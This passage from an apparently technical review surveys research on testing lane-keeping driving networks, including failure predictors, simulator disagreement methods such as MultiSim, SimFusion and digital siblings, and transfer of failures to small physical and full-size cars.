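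RoadFury's APFD of 0.80 is close to the best possible score, which is 0.81 when 38% of roads fail. That is roughly the failure rate found in *SensoDat* by random selection in 2025, and the 2026 timings imply the same share. RoadFury ranked a randomly chosen failing road ahead of a randomly chosen passing one about 98% of the time, compared with about 69% for KSERESNET.

It should be very hard for a model given only a road's points to reach 98% on new roads, because the outcomes depend on driver settings and failure rules that varied between collections, and a few drives would end differently if repeated. Entrants didn't know which suites they would face, but the organisers drew them from a public dataset that includes every outcome, and ITEP4SDC had been trained on that dataset. If the other entrants also trained on it, the top scores partly measure how well a network has memorised roads.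 Testing on roads driven after the entry deadline would show whether they do, and a suite of 100 takes less than two hours to drive.

### Which road features go with failure

*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler et al., 2026) uses instance space analysis, which maps tests in two dimensions so that those with similar properties and outcomes lie close together. The study took 6,122 roads from *SensoDat*, half of them from failed tests. Each had 19 features describing the road and 181 describing the drive, such as the standard deviation of the steering angle.

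They first kept the 16 features whose correlation with the outcome had a strength of at least 0.3. They then grouped similar features, tried combinations with one feature from each group, and kept the ten that best predicted the outcome. Finally, they computed two coordinates for each road by minimising

‖*F* − *BZ*‖² + ‖*Y* − *CZ*‖², with *Z* = *AF*

*F* contains the ten features of every road, *Y* the outcomes and *Z* the coordinates. The method adjusts the matrices *A*, *B* and *C*. The first term keeps the features recoverable from the map, and the second keeps the outcomes recoverable.

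Five of the ten features describe the road: its length, the largest and smallest turn angles, the spread of the angles, and the area its curves cover. The other five describe the drive. A random forest reached an F1 score of 0.889 with the road features, 0.783 with the drive features and 0.936 with both. The drive features exist only after the car has driven the road, so 0.889 is the relevant score for choosing which roads to simulate, although Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues present the combined model as a way to predict outcomes without simulation.

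Some of the drive features, such as the car's maximum height on a flat map, may also be symptoms of failure. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the changes in height to the body rolling in fast turns, but a car that slides off the asphalt may also bounce.

Road length was the strongest single feature (correlation −0.71), with shorter roads failing more often. But among Peltomäki and Porres's random roads, longer roads were harder for the same driver. The length effect in *SensoDat* may therefore come from the generators. Reversing or mirroring a road leaves its length unchanged, so one short failing road can produce several more. A classifier that learned from these roads to treat short roads as dangerous could prioritize the wrong roads in another suite.

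The number of failing roads is also unclear. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues write that their sample includes every failing road, which would make 3,061 in the dataset, or 9%, but the contest results imply about 12,000. A different rule for failure could explain the gap. The share of roads that fail matters for anyone who wants to use the classifier, because it affects how many of the flagged roads will fail. With road features alone, 91% of the roads the classifier flagged failed, in a sample where half of all roads failed. In a suite where only 5% fail, roughly a third of the roads it flags would fail.

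### Predicting failures of another driver

A predictor may learn that sharp bends are hard, which should hold for any car, or it may learn when one particular driver brakes too late. To find out which, Khatiri and colleagues trained their classifiers on one driver's results and tested them on the other's.

| Tested on | Trained on the same driver | Trained on the other driver |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, moderate | 67.9% | 41% |
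| Driver.AI | 49.1% | 47.8% |

The classifiers trained on Driver.AI were wrong about BeamNG.AI more often than chance. Transfer from BeamNG.AI to Driver.AI could reduce performance only slightly, since the classifiers had barely any skill on Driver.AI to begin with. The different failure rates also limit what a transfer test can show. BeamNG.AI failed on 45% of these roads and Driver.AI on 19%, so even a perfect predictor of BeamNG.AI's failures could be right about Driver.AI on at most 74% of the roads.

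The classifiers probably learned how each planner handles its speed. If they had learned mainly that tight bends are dangerous, that knowledge should have carried over at least in part. Driver.AI slows down for every bend according to a formula, so a tight radius alone shouldn't make it leave the lane, while BeamNG.AI at a moderate setting takes more risks. Gullu and colleagues also name speed as the main reason the car leaves the lane. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues expect to have to retrain their predictors for a new driver or simulator.

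Every predictor described here learned from BeamNG.AI or Driver.AI, so there is no evidence yet on whether they work for DAVE-2. DAVE-2 drove slowly in the contests and failed mainly because it steered badly, so the road geometry that predicts BeamNG.AI's failures could be nearly useless for predicting DAVE-2's.

The same problem arises when a single driver is updated. Regression testing follows a change to the software, but the contests score the tools on the same version of the driver whose failures they learned. After a change, the most important roads to test are those on which the car used to keep its lane but no longer does. A predictor trained on the old version's failures rates these roads as safe, so a selector skips them and a prioritizer puts them near the end.

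BeamNG.AI's aggression setting makes this easy to test. A tester could train a network on the cautious driver's results, use it to order the suite for the moderate driver, and measure how early the newly failing roads appear. The comparison should include a simple rule such as sorting roads by their tightest bend, which none of the contests used as a baseline. A network that can't beat that rule on a changed driver has learned nothing useful beyond the fact that sharp bends are hard.

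## Whether failures carry over to other simulators and small physical cars

A failure predictor trained on one driver's results did poorly on another driver's, and results may transfer just as poorly between simulators. Most of the failures described so far happened in BeamNG.tech, and they matter to a developer only if the same network would also fail elsewhere, ultimately on a real road.

A failure can carry over in three senses:

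- the same road makes the network fail again;
- the same kind of road, such as one with a single sharp bend, makes it fail again, though perhaps not the same individual roads;
- the network that does worse in one place also does worse in the other.

A developer needs the first to reproduce and repair a particular failure, but the third is enough for choosing between two versions of a network. The third could hold even if the two versions failed on completely different roads in each place.

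### What changes from one simulator to another

Simulators draw the road differently, so a network that learned to steer from one simulator's images may not be able to steer in another. Some researchers therefore train a separate copy of the network for each environment. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco, Riccio and Tonella instead trained one network on about 70,000 images, in equal parts from BeamNG.tech, the Udacity simulator and the Donkey Car simulator. They also gave all three simulators the same grey road, yellow centre line and green surroundings.

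The Udacity and Donkey Car simulators also differ from BeamNG.tech in treating the car as rigid, so the same steering command can produce a slightly different path.

Delays are a third difference. For *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues connected the same driver-assistance program to two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. PreScan exchanged data in step with the program, but Pro-SiVIC sent a message every 40 milliseconds whether or not the program was ready, and the program missed about one message in five. Borg and colleagues repeated every Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times to reduce the effect.

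### The same road in two simulators

Borg and colleagues ran the most direct test of the first claim, but they tested PeVi, which warns a driver about pedestrians, rather than a lane-keeping system. A search in each simulator produced 400 scenarios in which the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian. A scenario counted as unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then replayed each set in the other simulator.

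| Simulator in which the search ran | Unsafe scenarios | Still unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

The replay shows that the simulators aren't interchangeable, even though the two searches found almost the same number of unsafe scenarios. The transfer rate depends on which simulator the search ran in, so one rate can't describe a pair of simulators.

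PeVi gives warnings but doesn't brake, so it doesn't affect how the car moves. Yet in 125 of the 400 PreScan scenarios, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close in Pro-SiVIC, which must be due to how the simulators move them. A lane-keeping system steers the car, so small differences in motion can grow during the drive.

For lane-keeping, the best evidence comes from MultiSim, the generator that encodes roads as segment angles and lengths. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco describe a 70-metre road with three bends on which the network left its lane in BeamNG.tech and the Donkey Car simulator but not in Udacity. MultiSim tries to avoid such disagreements by driving every candidate road in two simulators during the search. It scores a road by the car's largest distance from the lane centre in each simulator,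 the difference between these distances, and how much the road differs from earlier ones. A small difference between the distances isn't enough, because the car may stay centred in both simulators on an easy road.

The study tested three lane-keeping networks: DAVE-2, a vision transformer, and TCP, which also receives points along the planned path. The team grouped failing roads by similar curvature and number of turns, picked three from each group, and drove each road five times in a simulator that the search hadn't used. A failure was valid only if the car failed all five times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for the digital siblings method described below and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

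The 47% for single-simulator search isn't directly comparable with MultiSim's 70%, because failures from a single simulator had to recur in both of the others, while MultiSim's had to recur in only one. If a failure had an independent 70% chance of recurring in each of the other simulators, it would recur in both 49% of the time, close to the 47% measured. A team could therefore get much of the benefit by searching in one simulator and replaying only the failures in a second. The comparison with digital siblings is fairer, since both methods use two simulators and one check. MultiSim's share of valid failures was only five points higher than that of digital siblings, though it found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures.

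The five-out-of-five rule is also strict. A road on which the network fails 90% of the time would meet it only 59% of the time, so some of the "invalid" failures may be real but not occur on every run.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco assume that a failure in all three simulators indicates a true defect in the network. Agreement between simulators rules out a quirk of one simulator as the cause, but the car could also fail in all three because a bend is too sharp for its speed. The sharpest bend in their example has a radius of about 4 metres, which at 30 km/h would require about 1.7 *g* of sideways acceleration, twice what ordinary tyres provide.

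### Predicting when a cheap simulator is enough

Driving every road in two simulators roughly doubles the computation a search needs. MultiSim reduces this by using a classifier to predict, from the road alone, whether the simulators will disagree, and skipping roads where disagreement is predicted. The team trained the classifier on earlier drives and reports that using it raised the median number of valid failures.

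*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) uses a similar prediction to combine a fast simulator with a slow one. It first runs a sample of scenarios in both and trains a classifier to predict whether the pass or fail results will match. During the search, a scenario runs in the fast simulator if the classifier predicts a match with high confidence, and in the slow one otherwise. Defaulting to the slow simulator matters because a failure that appears only there would otherwise go unnoticed, which is worse than wasting some search effort on a failure that appears only in the fast one.

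SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures, confirmed in the more compute-intensive simulator, as a search that used only that simulator, and it ran that simulator 31% fewer times. Choosing the simulator at random did not produce the same gain, so the prediction contributed to it. But SimFusion first needs paired runs for training, and a team that tests a system only briefly may not save enough compute to make up for them.

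The systems tested were Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, in scenarios where a pedestrian crossed or another car cut in, and FrenetiX, a motion planner, in highway lane changes. Neither is a lane-keeping network. The simpler simulators were 1.8 to 4 times as fast, partly because they gave the software obstacle positions directly instead of sensor data. This shortcut could work for a planner such as BeamNG.AI but not for DAVE-2, which steers from camera images.

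### The same kind of road: digital siblings

The digital siblings method compares groups of roads. Biagiola, Stocco, Riccio and Tonella designed it to predict how a network would drive in a digital twin, a simulator built to copy one particular vehicle. Many test teams have no access to a twin, so the method uses two general-purpose simulators, the siblings, instead. In their experiment, the siblings were BeamNG.tech and Udacity, and the twin was the Donkey Car simulator. They tested three lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, at up to 30 km/h.

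1. **Training.** One network learns from images of all three simulators, labelled with the steering of an autopilot.
2. **Search.** A test generator called DeepHyperion searches for roads separately in BeamNG.tech and Udacity. It uses illumination search, which tries to fill every cell of a feature map with the hardest road it can find. The axes are the number of turns and the sharpest curvature. The team ran the search five times for each network and simulator.
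3. **Migration.** The roads found in BeamNG.tech run in Udacity and the other way round, so both maps end up with the same roads in the same cells. If a cell has 3 failures among 4 roads found in BeamNG.tech and 1 among 4 roads from Udacity, its failure rate in BeamNG.tech is 4/8, or 0.5.
4. **Merging.** The method multiplies the two failure rates. If the same eight roads fail twice in Udacity, a rate of 0.25, the merged rate is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.
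5. **Comparison.** All the roads run in the Donkey Car simulator, and the team correlates its map with the merged one, cell by cell.

Multiplying gives a cell a high value only if the network often fails there in both siblings. In one cell, with a single bend and a curvature of 0.23, DAVE-2 failed on every road in both siblings and on half the roads in the twin. In another, with three bends and a curvature of 0.25, it failed only in Udacity, and the merged map correctly predicted no failures in the twin.

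The merged rate doesn't show whether the same roads failed in both simulators. In the example, it is 0.125 whether or not the two roads that failed in Udacity are among the four that failed in BeamNG.tech. It also doesn't predict the twin's failure rate. If half the roads in a cell fail in each simulator, the merged rate is 0.25, although each simulator alone suggests 0.5.

The table gives the correlation between the failure rates in the siblings and in the Donkey Car simulator. "Translated" images are simulated pictures that another neural network altered to look like photographs from a real Donkey Car.

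| Network | Images | BeamNG.tech alone | Udacity alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2 | Translated | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur | Translated | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch | Translated | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

All the correlations are positive and statistically significant, so a kind of road that is hard in one simulator tends to be hard in another. Merging the two simulators' maps improves little on BeamNG.tech alone. The merged map had the highest correlation in four of six cases, but its average over all six was 0.55, compared with 0.54 for BeamNG.tech alone and 0.47 for Udacity alone. When the team replaced failure rates in the siblings with the car's largest distance from the lane centre, BeamNG.tech alone correlated better than the merged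 map in every case.

The stronger argument for using two simulators is that a tester doesn't know beforehand which one is more like the target. Merging their results protected against choosing the worse one in every case except Epoch with translated images. Whether this protection is worth twice the simulation time depends on how much the tester already knows about the simulators.

The correlations are lower with translated images, possibly because failures were rarer. On 25 random roads in the Donkey Car simulator, the networks finished 95% of drives with translated images and 69% with simulated ones. When failures are rare, one or two unlucky drives can change a cell's value a lot. If rarity does explain the lower correlations, the method works least well for good networks, whose few failures are the hardest to find by other means.

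Borg and colleagues' pedestrian scenarios also test the second claim, with a worse result. They trained a decision tree in each simulator to describe when PeVi fails. In PreScan the main condition was a car speed above 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC it was the pedestrian's direction and walking speed. The only condition that predicted failure in both was a car speed of at least 72 km/h. A team using one simulator to decide which situations to fix would therefore have chosen mostly different ones with the other. Two features of a road's shape may transfer better than the speeds and positions of a car and a pedestrian, but no experiment compares them directly.

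### The small physical car and the ranking of models

The digital siblings experiment went no further than the Donkey Car simulator, so it doesn't show whether failures carry over to a physical car. To justify using the simulator as a stand-in, Biagiola's team cited *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), which found no significant difference between steering angles in the simulator and on the physical Donkey Car. But the same study found that the car's position on the track differed significantly for all three networks, and Stocco and colleagues warn that steering angles alone would have led them to the wrong conclusion.

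They used a 1:16 scale car on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, and rebuilt the track in the simulator from a photograph. They matched the camera's height, field of view and frame rate, and calibrated the steering so that the same command turned the wheels by the same angle in both. They trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each environment, on 30 laps driven by hand. Each of the six networks then completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

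The physical car can't measure its distance from the centre of the track, so Stocco and colleagues trained a network to estimate it from the camera images. The average error was 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the track's width. The physical car drove less smoothly than the simulated one, with more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest several causes, including noisy images, delays between prediction and steering, friction, and battery voltage, which affected the driving if it fell too low.

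They provoked failures by corrupting the camera images, as they did in their later study of offline testing. Here they used 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, so each network drove 95 laps in each environment.

| Network | Laps completed without leaving the track, simulator | Laps completed without leaving the track, physical car |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 38 | 29 |
| Chauffeur | 32 | 27 |
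| Epoch | 18 | 23 |

The three networks rank in the same order in both environments, which is the best evidence for the third claim. This evidence is still weak, because three networks would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, and DAVE-2 led Chauffeur by only two laps on the physical car. With adversarial images, which an attacker designs to push the car to one side, the order was again the same in both environments, but DAVE-2 was now the worst of the three. Because the ranking changed with the kind of test, a team that ranks networks by their failures on generated roads can't assume the same order for bad weather.

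Stocco and colleagues also compared individual tests, scoring the severity of each by how badly the car left the track and how early in the lap. The simulator and the physical car had the same score in 58% of the altered-image tests. They agreed more often on whether a test passed or failed. Of 86 tests that passed in the simulator, 25 failed on the car. (The table's simulator column adds up to 88, a small mismatch in the paper's figures.) Combined with the totals, this implies that the pass-or-fail results matched in about 85% of tests, and that about nine in ten simulator failures also occurred on the car. Chance alone would give about 59% agreement, because most tests failed in both places.

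The simulator predicted the effects of brightness, contrast and saturation changes less accurately than those of most other alterations. With these changes, DAVE-2 completed 7 of 15 laps in the simulator but only 1 on the physical car, and Chauffeur completed 6 and 1. Adversarial images caused more failures in the simulator than on the car. Chauffeur completed 4 of 12 laps with them in the simulator and all 12 on the car, perhaps because noise in real images disrupted the attack.

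A tester can use the simulator to decide which tests to repeat on the car. Stocco and colleagues ran each image through the network many times with random parts of it switched off, and used the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. Among tests that had passed in the simulator, 21 of the 42 with above-median uncertainty failed on the car, compared with 4 of the other 44. Skipping those 44 would have roughly halved the physical testing and missed 4 of the 25 failures.

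The car's small size also affects the results. Scaled up by 16, the track would be about 8 metres wide and 176 metres long, roughly a two-lane road. The car drove at 5 km/h. A full-size car on the scaled-up track would need the same sideways acceleration in bends at four times the speed, or 20 km/h. During a delay of 0.05 seconds, about one camera frame, the small car moves 7 centimetres, or 13% of the track's width, and the full-size car moves 28 centimetres, or about 3% of its road's width. Delays therefore matter about four times as much on the small car. Some of its failures may not occur on a full-size car, and a slow indoor car can't reproduce some full-size failures, such as sliding on a wet road at high speed.

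### Tests on a full-size car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered live camera images in a Volkswagen Passat. A steering network modelled on DAVE-2 drove the car at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. The task is close to lane-keeping, but the network had to find the drivable part of the street instead of following lines. They also tested Autoware Mini with laser sensors, but it is not a lane-keeping system.

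The study compared a full-size car's drives with its network's errors on recorded images and used no simulator, so it doesn't test whether simulated failures carry over. It confirms that the car can fail even when the network's errors on recordings are small. A filter that keeps only an image's fine detail caused an average squared error of 0.10 on recordings, but with the filter at full strength, the car hit an obstacle near the end of the route. Simulated raindrops caused an error of 0.80, but the car completed the route with them at full strength.

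The study also shows why the first claim is hard to test on real roads. Lambertenghi and colleagues could change the images within milliseconds, but the street stayed the same, and no one is likely to build a generated road at full size to test whether a car leaves it. The Donkey Car experiment also varied only the images.

A small car makes such a test practical. At 1:16 scale, the contests' 200-metre map becomes a square 12.5 metres on each side, which fits in a sports hall, and a 100-metre road becomes about 6 metres of taped track. A team could lay out ten roads on which a network fails in two simulators and ten on which it passes in both, then drive each road ten times. Stocco and colleagues needed about five minutes per physical test, so the 200 drives would take about 17 hours, plus the time to tape the roads.
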